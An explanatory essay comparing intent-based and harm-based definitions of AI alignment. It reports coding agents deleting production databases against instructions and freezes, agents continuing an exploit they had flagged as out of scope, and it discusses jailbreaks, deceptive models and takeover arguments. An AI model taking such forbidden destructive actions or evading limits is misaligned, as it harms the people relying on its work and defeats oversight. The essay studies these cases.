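# Should AI alignment be defined by intent or by harm?

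## What alignment, harm and intent mean

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to behave as people want. Researchers use the word "alignment" in two ways that can lead to opposite verdicts on the same behaviour. A system is aligned under the intent definition if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it fails. The operator is the person or organisation the system acts for. A system is aligned under the harm definition only if it does not cause harm, whatever it was trying to do.

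Both definitions are in use. BlueDot, which runs a course on AI alignment, defines it by intent. It lists a well-known version by the researcher Paul Christiano, in which an aligned system "is trying to do what H wants it to do", where H is the operator. The post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* uses a separate term, impact alignment, for an agent that takes no actions people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic.

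The definitions differ on whether a system that does damage while trying to help is misaligned. BlueDot gives the example of medical AI that tries to give accurate recommendations but makes dangerous ones, and treats this as a problem of competence, not alignment. Under the harm definition, the same system is misaligned once its advice hurts a patient. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds both senses of alignment in recent research and wants people to keep them distinct, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to do none.

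For now, harm has its everyday meaning, which is that someone ends up worse off, whether in health, money or lost work. The person harmed may be someone other than the operator. The definition by intent depends only on the operator's wishes, so it counts harm to outsiders only as far as the operator cares about them.

### Models, training and agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers. It adjusts them a little at a time so that the model's outputs score better on a measure the developers have chosen, called the training objective. Engineers also call this measure a loss function if training lowers its value, or a reward function if training raises it.

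The objective is a stand-in for what the developers want, and BlueDot's account of training describes two ways that training can go wrong. First, the developers can choose a poor objective. If they want to make a company valuable, they need a measure that a machine can score, such as a rising share price, but a system that hacks the stock exchange could then score very well. Second, the system can learn the wrong goal even when the developers reward the right thing. If they reward it for solving mazes, and every maze in training has its exit in the bottom right corner, it may learn to head for that corner and get stuck in mazes where the exit is somewhere else.

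BlueDot uses "try" to mean what a system appears to be optimising, judging by how it chooses between actions. A maze-solver can try to reach a corner in this sense without having any inner life. BlueDot concedes that this account fits some current systems badly. Developers train a language model largely to produce text that people rate highly, and other people then connect it to tools and prompt it towards some goal, so it is unclear which objective its behaviour ought to match.

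A language model connected to tools in this way is an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex describes coding agents that act autonomously through file systems, version-control software and package managers, and includes a section on avoiding "data-destructive actions". If a chatbot wrongly recommends deleting a file, a person still has to delete it and may think twice, whereas an agent with the right permissions can delete it directly. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued similarly in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that systems that only recommend have limited potential for harm, while systems with direct control can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

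### The deleted database

One example will serve throughout. An engineer asks an agent to free disk space on a company's server. The agent finds a large database and deletes it. People still need what was in it, and they have no other copy. There are four versions of how this came about:

1. The engineer had told the agent, wrongly, that the database was unused.
2. Nobody had told the agent anything about the database. It took the database to be unused and never checked.
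3. Before the deletion, the agent saw a warning that other programs were still using the database. It went on anyway.
4. The agent wanted to do damage, and the request gave it the opportunity.

The loss is the same in all four versions, so if the outcome is the only test, the agent is misaligned every time. If alignment is defined by intent, the agent with the wrong information (version 1) is aligned and the hostile agent (version 4) is not. The other two are harder to classify. The agent that never checks may be trying to help and doing it badly, or it may care about nothing except the free space. Whether the agent that received the warning is aligned depends largely on whether it misread the warning or understood it and put the task first.

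Something close to versions 2 and 3 has already happened. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database (the live one that customers depend on) of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the database and the backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* adds that the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, where developers test changes, and that it reportedly used an access token with broad permissions. The agent wrote "I guessed instead of verifying" when the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

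That sounds like version 2. But Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent also had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. A standing prohibition is a kind of warning, which moves the case towards version 3. The agent's confession doesn't settle the matter, because the model produced it afterwards in reply to a question, and it may have little to do with what caused the deletion.

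The other case is closer to version 3 from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin said the system was under a "code and action freeze", meant to stop all changes to live systems. Both stories come mainly from Crane's and Lemkin's own social media posts, so the details deserve some caution.

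### Whose intent

Calling a harm "unintended" leaves open who didn't intend it, and there are at least three possibilities. The user, who types the request, may want harm. The developer, who trained the model or built the product around it, intended the system to do certain things and not others. The system itself may also be said to aim at something, in the modest sense that applies to the maze-solver.

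The operator is often the user, but not always. When a shop puts an agent on its website to handle complaints, the agent acts for the shop, and the customer is only a user. Writers who favour the definition by intent also do not all agree on whose intent counts. Christiano's wording refers to the operator, while BlueDot's own refers to the system's creators. The difference matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbroken model does what the user wants, against the developer's wishes. BlueDot counts this as an alignment problem (among other things), but someone who took the user to be the operator would have to call the model aligned.

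"Harm without intent" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that no human intended harm, that no machine did, or that neither did. The database example covers all three if we suppose that the engineer in version 1 was lying. He knew that people needed the data, but he had a grudge against the company and told the agent that the database was unused so that the agent would delete it. In this case the human means harm and the machine does not. This is misuse, which is harm that a user intends and uses the system to bring about. In version 4 the machine means harm and the engineer only wants disk space. If the engineer in version 1 was honestly mistaken, or if the agent failed to check, neither of them intended harm.

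*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "misuse" for humans deliberately causing harm, "misalignment" for AI systems knowingly acting against the developer's intent, and "accidents" for decisions, by humans or by AI, that lead to harm without anyone realising the consequences. Other writers add structural harm, which arises from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault. Under the paper's definitions, an AI system that acts against the developer's intent is misaligned only if it does so knowingly. Version 3 involves no malice, but "accident" seems too kind a word for an agent that had the warning in front of it. "Recklessness", which means continuing despite signs of harm but without aiming to cause it, is closer.

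A similar case arose in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked outside systems. Raj wrote in a newspaper article, *Why OpenAI's rogue agent has the tech world worried*, that there was no evidence the system had formed intentions of its own, and that attacking an external target was just a more effective way to reach its objective. Großmann, on what appears to be the same episode, quotes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which one agent had written that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and that the agents should continue. Both accounts can be true, because an agent with no malice and no goal beyond its task can still produce text showing that it had registered the limits of what people wanted. Saying the system had no intentions of its own is therefore too hasty, at least if intention includes going ahead with something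 one has identified as out of bounds.

Naming the party still leaves some ambiguity because, as Großmann points out, a person's intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed. In version 2, the honest engineer's instruction was to free disk space. His broader goal was presumably to keep the company's systems running, he perhaps expected some old log files to disappear, and he would never have endorsed the loss of live data. The deletion satisfies the instruction but conflicts with the other three. Großmann worries that unless people specify the relevant intention before they look at the outcome, they can describe almost any harmful result as "unintended", which would leave the word with little meaning.

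### Harm without malice since 1960

The concern predates modern machine learning. Wiener, a mathematician, had seen programs learn to beat their own programmers at checkers when he wrote *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). In his examples, nobody intends the harm that results. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A military machine learns from war games whose rules for victory don't match what the country wants, and it wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener compared such machines to magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment after factory machinery kills his son.

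Wiener's warning applies to machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene in time, as when PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. With such machines, he wrote, we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People usually remember only the part about purpose.

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this worry in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argued that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible. It would then resist any attempt to change that goal and start turning first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. A well-meaning team of programmers could cause this by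 making a big mistake in designing the goal system.

Raj's newspaper retelling of the paperclip example fairly describes the problem as "not malice but excessive optimisation", but the example does not help anyone choose between defining alignment by intent and defining it by harm. The machine has no malice, but it deliberately pursues an aim its makers did not want, so it is misaligned under both definitions. The agent in version 1 differs because it is trying to do what the engineer wants but has the wrong facts.

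Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence tended to become needlessly speculative, so they wrote about an ordinary engineering problem instead. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a working AI system badly. In their running example, a cleaning robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because an objective that covers one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change in the world that the task did not require and nobody asked for. An agent judged only by the amount of free disk space likewise has no reason to spare a database.

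The word "unintended" in this definition refers to what the designer intended, not to the system's own aims. The paper broadly describes an accident as a case where a human designer had an objective in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) follows this usage and specifies that "accidental" does not mean random or caused by a malfunction, since a system can carry out its task effectively and still bring about what its designers were trying to avoid. On that reading, even version 4 could count as an accident if the hostile agent resulted from careless training by developers who only wanted a tool for tidying disks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* would classify the same agent under misalignment because it acted knowingly.

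## The definition by intent

The usual wording of the definition by intent comes from a short April 2018 post, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, that writers on AI safety still cite. In it, Christiano (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The alignment problem is then how to build powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators. The field normally defines alignment by aims rather than results. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, describes the standard idea of value alignment as getting AI systems to pursue goals or encode values that in some sense match human ones. Christiano's definition is narrower because only H's wishes count.

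Christiano compares an aligned system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant may be badly informed, or not very bright, and is still aligned, because Christiano uses the word for the assistant's motives and not for knowledge or ability. If the assistant learned everything there is to know about H, the work would improve but the assistant would be no more aligned than before. He lists four mistakes that an aligned system can make:

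- It can misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what H wants at a particular moment.
- It can lack some fact about the world, and so not see that an action has a bad side effect.
- It can know about the side effect but not know H well enough to realise that H would mind.
- It can build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one.

The fourth mistake shows how little the definition promises about safety, since the new system might do anything at all.

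### Apples and oranges

The phrase "trying to do what H wants" has two readings, which philosophers call de dicto ("of what is said") and de re ("of the thing"). In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. On the de re reading, A is not trying to do what H wants, because H wants oranges and A is trying to get apples. On the de dicto reading, A is trying to do what H wants, because A aims to do whatever H wants and is only mistaken about what that is. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so A is aligned by his definition even though it buys apples.

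An agent can also pass on the de re reading but fail on the de dicto one. Suppose a developer trained an agent to fetch oranges, and it fetches them with no regard for H. It is trying to get something H wants, but only because H happens to like oranges. If H developed an allergy to them, the agent would keep bringing them.

On the de dicto reading, an agent that aims to do what H wants must also deal with its own uncertainty in the way H would want. It should ask about the fruit if the choice matters to H, it isn't confident of the answer, and the question wouldn't be too annoying. It can misjudge this too, for instance by failing to ask because it doesn't understand when it may interrupt, and Christiano counts that as another mistake an aligned system can make.

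He also calls his own definition "extremely imprecise". One problem is the word "trying", because a system may not be trying to achieve the objective it was trained on, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness without making it their motive. He thinks "what H wants" is even more problematic. In the comments under the post, he explained that he meant "want" in an idealised sense that is hard to define, not whatever H happens to think at the time. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, objected that most readers would take the word in its everyday sense.

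The idealised sense is close to Großmann's category of outcomes a person would have endorsed. Christiano can use it to say that the engineer who asked for disk space also wanted the live data to survive.

### Why the definition is narrow

Christiano accepts that a broader definition, or the de re reading, would be defensible. He prefers his own because a broader definition would include many subproblems that he thinks are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques.

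Before he wrote the post, he objected in an exchange with Dai to calling a system aligned if running it leads to good long-term outcomes. By that definition, he argued, research in fundamental physics would be alignment research, since a system that knew too little physics might set off a catastrophe by accident. After writing the post, he gave another commenter a list of further cases he would not call alignment problems, including a system that gives in to a threat when it should have refused. People will face these problems whether or not they build AI, he wrote, and the techniques for solving them probably have little to do with building a system that won't kill its makers. An AI system might well solve many of them, but that wouldn't make them alignment problems, just as a famous conjecture in mathematics wouldn't become an alignment problem because an AI system might prove it.

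These reasons are fairly good for deciding how to divide up research, but much weaker for judging a particular system after it has done damage. A company that has lost its data has no particular reason to care whether the fault belongs to an urgent research field.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah defended the narrow definition at more length in a comment under the post. He compared two ways of dividing the work of building AI systems that do what people want. In the older one, which he called the definition-optimisation decomposition, researchers first define the behaviour they want, typically as a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes), and then work out how to build a system that optimises for it. In the one he saw in Christiano's post, which he called the motivation-competence decomposition, they first build a system that tries to do what people want, and then make it competent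 enough to succeed.

Shah had several reasons for preferring the split into motivation and competence. If the definition of the wanted behaviour is even slightly off, a powerful optimiser may produce very bad outcomes. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises hard for it. Shah thought the incompetence of a well-motivated system would probably cause small problems rather than large ones. He could also point to people who are genuinely trying to help someone else, but he couldn't imagine a person writing down the best behaviour for all of his goals. The newer split also leaves room for the system to consult people as it goes along, which is awkward if the definition has to be complete at the start.

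He conceded that the approach was informal and had received little study. He also expected many researchers to argue that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave as if it were maximising a utility function, which would bring back the old problems.

The claim that incompetence causes small problems depends on what counts as small. Shah was comparing mistakes with human extinction, and by that standard the loss of PocketOS's production database is a small problem, though it was a large one for PocketOS and its customers.

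### Urgency and competence

Dai thought Shah's split could be useful but denied that the urgent problems all fall under motivation. Two problems that worried him were how to help people understand their own values better and how to defend those values against manipulation by other AI systems. Both count as competence under the split, and Dai feared people would conclude that both problems could wait.

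He argued that a system with good motives could corrupt human values without meaning to. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. Or it might sincerely respond to a request for help with an ethical question with an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

Shah replied that a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until people understood them. Dai agreed that realising this was easy, but thought that actually helping would be much harder. He also asked how a system could tell which actions are high-impact before it knows what people value. Shah suggested that it could ask for approval before doing anything that would look crazy to a human, much as employees sense which decisions need their manager's consent. Dai objected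 that people have proved to be safe judges only in a narrow range of situations, and that a far more capable system could corrupt them just by asking the wrong questions.

In part of his reply, Christiano estimated a more than one in three chance that AI would become solidly superhuman within about two decades. He guessed that misalignment would then destroy perhaps 20% of the value of the future, which makes the expected loss about 0.3% a year. He thought work on how values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Dai considered the two risks comparable and put each above 20% if superhuman AI came that soon. Christiano called his calculation rough, and Dai wasn't sure how to argue for his own figure, so the estimates are mostly useful for showing how much they disagreed.

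The two sides came closer on the definition itself. Shah said he would support using the split without any implication about urgency. Christiano wrote that it was bad to use a definition to set research priorities by implication, and that he shouldn't have put his two reasons as he did. Elsewhere in the thread he maintained that his definition picks out one high-priority problem, not every such problem. So Dai's objection doesn't refute the definition by intent, but it does count against assuming that whatever can still go wrong with an aligned system is minor.

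Some of the dispute was about the meaning of the word "alignment". Dai pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, had published a definition of alignment that covers everything needed for advanced AI to produce good outcomes. Christiano doubted that many people used the word so broadly in practice. He eventually settled on the term "intent alignment" for his own concept, which avoids most of the confusion.

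Dai also doubted that motivation and competence can be cleanly separated. He imagined a system that combines a perfect imitation of a helpful person with a superintelligent question-answering machine. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, the machine starts optimising for something terrible, and the world ends. Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation never wanted the world destroyed. He then said that the combined system has no single motivation, and that if pressed he would call it a failure of motivation. Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question. On this view, the same system can be aligned in one situation and misaligned in another.

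### How wrong an aligned system can be

Every system will be wrong about its operator in some respect, and a large enough error may mean that the system no longer counts as trying to do what the operator wants. Dai asked how large that error must be. He gave the example of a system that uses a hand-written procedure to work out what its user wants. The procedure generally works well, but it misses the user's objection to "mindcrime", which here means running simulations that contain suffering minds. Christiano still counted the system as aligned, because it is trying to do what the user wants and makes a moral error. He contrasted it with a system that plots to kill everyone and keeps the plot secret because it knows its operator doesn't want this.

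Christiano offered no formal definition and said that nobody else had a convincing one. No realistic system will know everything relevant about its operator's preferences, so any usable definition of alignment has to tolerate some errors, and there may be no sharp line between success and failure.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, raised the same difficulty about inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. If the system starts from bad assumptions about how people behave, it may infer an entirely wrong goal. Kosoy asked whether such a system is trying to do what the user wants and getting it wrong, or pursuing something unrelated. She thought the answer depended on how people interpret the algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself. Shah said that the system she described was not aligned by intent,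 though he acknowledged the fuzziness.

Christiano would call a system aligned even if it was seriously wrong about the user's values, while Shah would not if it was completely wrong. The size of the error therefore seems to matter, but neither gave a way to measure it. Christiano's contrast with the secret plot is easier to apply, since the verdict depends on whether the system knows that its operator objects and goes ahead anyway. However, a system could then do any amount of damage by mistake and still count as aligned.

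Kosoy's main objection concerned this kind of damage. She argued that a system that "means well" can carry out a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for its user. In her example, a user's AI system, Alpha, comes to believe that it is in a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence, Beta. Alpha takes an irreversible action because the user would approve of it in the simulated world. Alpha means to help its user throughout, but it is actually in our world, where the action serves Beta's purposes.

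Shah thought this possible in theory but surprising in practice, especially if developers train systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them and they defer to people on drastic steps. If Alpha can predict that the user would refuse, it isn't corrigible and would be hard to call aligned by intent. Kosoy answered that Alpha's false belief might prevent it from predicting the refusal. She also took the appeal to corrigibility as an admission that good intent isn't enough.

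Shah largely granted that intent alignment leaves some failures uncovered, but argued that it was still better to work on. He imagined someone who has to say whether 21 tosses of a fair coin gave more heads or more tails. One machine is easy to build but misreports each toss 1% of the time. Another is perfect but has only a 50% chance of being finished in time. Using the imperfect machine would give the right answer about 97% of the time. Relying on the perfect machine, and guessing if it isn't ready, would give the right answer 75% of the time. If the numbers are roughly realistic, which Shah did not claim, this is a good argument about where to put research effort, but it doesn't help Alpha's user. Kosoy's scenario is exotic, but the agent whose engineer wrongly told it that the database was unused fails in the same way, by taking an irreversible action based on a false belief.

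### When the operator wants harm

Christiano describes the alignment problem as getting an AI system to try to do the right thing, but this matches his definition only if what the operator wants is right. Under that definition, a system can be fully aligned with an operator who wants to hurt someone.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take up this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI that outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive work. They use the narrow definition, citing Christiano. They argue that misaligned AGI may try to take control from humanity, because power and resources help with almost any goal. If AGI is aligned, it will pursue whatever goals its operators have, including "thoughtless or even malicious goals", and a small group could use it to seize power over everyone else.

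The second danger depends on avoiding the first. People who can't get an AGI to act reliably on their goals can't use it to run a dictatorship, so catastrophic misuse requires a system that is at least fairly well aligned with the people misusing it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the relation as a trade-off that varies with circumstances, not an inescapable dilemma. They think alignment methods that don't increase the risk of misuse are possible in principle, but conclude that many current techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly do increase it. They therefore want other protections too, including good governance and AI control methods, which aim to stop a system doing damage even if it is misaligned.

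The takeover half of the argument is more speculative than the misuse half. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system could seize power with little effort, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, for which more power is nearly always useful. They claim only that the takeover argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. The misuse half needs much less support, because if an aligned system does what its operator wants, and some operators want to cause harm, then some aligned systems will try to cause harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that the same trade-off might exist for current AI systems, with less at stake.

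An aligned agent can cause harm without anyone being malicious. Suppose the database belongs to another firm that shares the server, and the engineer knows this and doesn't care. The agent also knows it and deletes the database to free the space. By this definition, the agent is aligned and hasn't even made a mistake, since it is doing what its operator wants.

A defender of the definition by intent could use Christiano's idealised sense of "want" to argue that the engineer, on reflection, would not want to ruin another firm. That may be true of a careless engineer, but not of one who has thought about it and still doesn't care. If we treat the developer as the operator, as BlueDot in effect does with jailbreaks, a system that refuses the engineer would count as aligned, but whether a system is aligned would then depend entirely on what the developer wants.

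The better defence is to accept the result. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves distinguish the technical question of how to align AI with given goals from the ethical question of which goals those should be. A definition of alignment can address the technical question and leave the ethical one to ethics and law. This is consistent, but it means outsiders learn nothing about their safety from hearing that a system is aligned, unless they also know whose wishes it follows and what those wishes are.

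### The four versions of the deleted database

In version 1 the engineer honestly but wrongly tells the agent that the database is unused. The agent is aligned, because it is trying to do what he wants and just doesn't know that the database is in use. If the engineer is lying out of a grudge, the agent is still aligned, but the reason depends on who its operator is. If the operator is the engineer, the agent is doing exactly what he wants, and if it is the company, the agent is like the system that bought apples, because it is trying to serve the company but a false belief leads it to do the opposite.

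Version 2, in which the agent assumes that the database is unused and never checks, is less clear. An agent trying to do what the engineer wants should weigh the trouble of asking against the damage a wrong guess could do. Here a question takes a minute and the deletion is permanent, so the failure to ask is evidence, though not proof, that the agent wasn't trying very hard to do what he wanted. A weak model may not know that an old-looking database could still be in use, and then the failure is one of competence.

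In version 3, the agent goes ahead after a warning that other programs are using the database. It is aligned if it misread the warning, but not if it understood the warning and knew that the engineer would object. It is also aligned if it understood the risk but wrongly believed that the engineer would accept it to free up space. Under the definition by intent, then, recklessness is not in itself misalignment, because an assistant may take risks that it sincerely believes its operator would take. Such a belief is less plausible in the PocketOS case, because the agent had reportedly been instructed not to run destructive commands.

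The agent in version 4 wants to do damage, so it is misaligned. It would be misaligned even if the database turned out to be a worthless duplicate and nobody lost anything.

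## The definition by harm

The definition by harm judges a system by what happens when people run it. In a version older than Christiano's post, Yudkowsky (2015) describes alignment as the problem of developing advanced machine intelligences such that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The description comes from *AI alignment*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose broad use of the word Dai had cited against Christiano. He is defining a field of research, and he treats "good" as a placeholder for complicated ideas that are still under debate. Anyone who uses his definition to test a single system would therefore look at its results, but would still have to decide which results are good.

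*Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, published by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger in November 2020, defines an agent as impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge bad. This is easier to apply than a definition by intent because it only requires judging the agent's actions, not working out what it was trying to do.

### Doing no harm and doing good

Hubinger's version is much weaker than Yudkowsky's in one respect, because it requires only the absence of bad actions, not benefit. An agent that responded to every request for disk space by doing nothing would be useless but impact aligned, and so would a computer that nobody had switched on.

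A system that does good may also be useless to its owner. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) imagines that philosophers discover the correct moral theory and developers build it into every AI agent. A family sends its agent to do the weekly shopping, and it never comes back because the theory requires it to build wells for the world's poorest people instead. Baum argues that moral agreement wouldn't settle how far an agent should follow its user. A rule against harm lets the user decide what the agent is for, and only limits what it may do to achieve that purpose.

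However, "does no harm" can also be the stricter requirement. In another of Baum's examples, a household robot sees a bus about to hit a child. It saves the child by pushing a bystander aside, and the bystander gets hurt. The result is good overall, but a rule against causing any harm, taken literally, would forbid the push. Hubinger's wording probably allows it, because most people wouldn't judge the push to be a bad action. Impact alignment thus already includes a judgement about which harms are acceptable.

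### People other than the operator

Großmann describes a "consequence-sensitive" sense of misalignment, in which behaviour is misaligned because it harms individuals or society. This includes costs that fall on outsiders and harm that many systems cause together. He credits this sense to Gabriel and Keeling's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). Gabriel and Keeling think human intentions are an incomplete target for alignment because intentions don't adequately guide AI systems that work in many domains. They would align AI with principles that come from a fair process and that people can justify publicly.

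Under their proposal, as under the definition by harm, the operator's wishes don't determine whether a system is aligned. The proposal isn't a test of outcomes, though, since a system could follow fair principles and still hurt someone by accident.

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) likewise distinguishes direct alignment, which concerns the operator, from social alignment, which considers the welfare of everyone the system affects. But social alignment still concerns only the system's goals, and an agent with perfectly public-spirited goals could delete the database because it had the wrong facts. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* also focuses on goals. It separates "aimability", getting AI systems to do what their makers or users intend, from "goalcraft", choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes, and it describes almost all technical alignment work as aimability.

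The definition by harm therefore changes Christiano's in two ways. It includes people besides the operator, and it is based on the AI's results instead of its aims. Someone could accept either change and reject the other.

### Good intent and capability robustness

Hubinger also explained how good aims lead to harmless results. An agent's behavioural objective is whatever it appears to be optimising for. The agent is intent aligned if a version of it that pursued this objective without ever making a mistake would be impact aligned. It is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioural objective even in situations unlike those in its training.

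According to *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, an agent that is both intent aligned and capability robust is impact aligned. Because it is intent aligned, it would do nothing that people would judge bad if it pursued its objective perfectly. It also pursues that objective effectively, even in unfamiliar situations, because it is capability robust, so its actual behaviour should be harmless too.

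Hubinger defines intent alignment differently from Christiano, through impact alignment and with humans in general as the judges rather than one operator. An agent that faithfully served an operator with murderous plans would be aligned by Christiano's definition and misaligned by Hubinger's.

The decomposition helps identify what went wrong. Hubinger classifies deception as a failure of intent alignment, because a deceptive model is trying to do the wrong thing. BlueDot's medical AI, which tries to give accurate advice but gets it wrong, fails at capability robustness. Hubinger also divides intent alignment into two parts, which correspond to the two ways BlueDot says training can go wrong. A poor training objective is a failure of outer alignment, and an agent that learns the wrong goal from a good objective, like the maze-solver, lacks objective robustness.

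The weak point is the word "well" in the definition of capability robustness. A commenter under the post imagined a well-intentioned AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI system. They asked in what sense this researcher lacks capability robustness, and had no answer. One possible answer is that the researcher wanted a good future and did terribly by that standard. But then robustness depends on how things turn out, including facts the researcher may have had no way of knowing. An agent could also perform well on almost every occasion and cause a catastrophe on the remaining one. Hubinger's implication holds only if performing well rules out any mistake that people would judge bad, which makes it nearly true by definition.

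The same commenter pointed out that no agent can do very well in every unfamiliar situation, so there has to be some limit on which situations count. Another commenter, writing a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, expected performance to rise smoothly as models get more computing power and data. On this view, there may be no clear line between an agent that has learned the wrong objective and one that pursues the right objective badly. I think the decomposition is still usable as a rough guide to causes, though it isn't much of a guarantee.

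The converse doesn't hold, because an agent can be harmless without having good aims. Another comment under the post gives the example of a weak robot that wants only to beat its owner at chess, and does so by making good chess moves, which nobody objects to. A stronger robot with the same objective might work out how to drug the owner's tea. An agent that pursued winning perfectly would drug the tea, so neither robot is intent aligned by Hubinger's definition, but the weak one is impact aligned. An agent can also be harmless without being capability robust, for instance if it stops work whenever it meets something unfamiliar. A record of harmless behavior is therefore weak evidence of good aims, especially if the developers are about to make the system more capable.

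### Aims against outcomes

Aims and outcomes can vary independently, which gives four cases:

| | Harmless outcome | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless aim** | The agent wants to free disk space and deletes old log files that nobody needs. | The agent wants to free disk space and deletes a live database, because the engineer wrongly said it was unused. |
| **Harmful aim** | The agent wants to do damage and deletes a database that turns out to be a worthless duplicate. | The agent wants to do damage and deletes a live database. |

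The two definitions agree about the agent that deletes old log files and about the hostile agent that destroys live data. They disagree about the misinformed agent, which is aligned by intent but misaligned by harm. They also disagree about the hostile agent that deletes a duplicate, which is misaligned by intent but, on this occasion, aligned by harm. The agents that never checked or that continued after a warning are usually classified the same way as the misinformed agent, though they have less of an excuse.

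The rows match the definition by intent only if the operator wants nothing harmful, because an agent that adopts a malicious operator's aim is still aligned under Christiano's definition.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, use a similar table with norms in place of aims. A system that follows the norm "be honest" may do harm by revealing a friend's secret, and one that breaks a norm of loyalty may do good by reporting its user's fraud. They call behaviour misaligned only if it breaks the norm, causes harm and comes with a self-interested justification. This is narrower than either definition because it excludes both the misinformed agent and the hostile agent that deletes a duplicate. They accept that harm from rigid rule-following matters for AI safety, but their experiments leave it out because the safe choice in the dilemmas they gave three language models was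 also meant to be the harmless one.

Their "misalignment rate" doesn't fit this definition very well. It is the share of trials in which a model chooses an action that enforces a norm but may do harm. In one set of dilemmas, a model working as a personal assistant can tell a user's partner about the user's hidden addiction, because partners supposedly have a right to know. That looks like harmful norm-following, which the table puts in a different cell from misalignment.

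Baum separates outcome from execution, but by "outcome" he means the result of the task. In his example, Peter asks his AI assistant, Adam, to book a table at a restaurant. Peter gets the table, so Adam is outcome aligned, even if Adam bribed the staff or threatened the shift manager to get it. Baum treats those acts as a matter of execution. The definition by harm covers the threat as well as the booking, so Adam can be outcome aligned in Baum's sense and misaligned by harm.

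Baum calls a system safe to the extent that it resists harmful malfunctions in its intended uses. An AI system that attacks critical infrastructure for terrorists, as its designers planned, can therefore be completely safe in Baum's sense, though it is misaligned under the definition by harm.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX is a real case of harm without a harmful aim. Boeing added the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the aircraft handled differently from earlier 737s when its nose was high. MCAS used the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle was too large, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

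The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Indonesia's official investigation listed the reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash, along with the lack of guidance about MCAS in flight manuals and pilot training.

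One can argue that MCAS was aligned even though it killed people. Its designers wanted it to lower the nose when the angle of attack was too large. It received false data indicating that the angle was too large, so it lowered the nose. On this account, MCAS did what its designers wanted as far as its information allowed, like Christiano's badly informed assistant.
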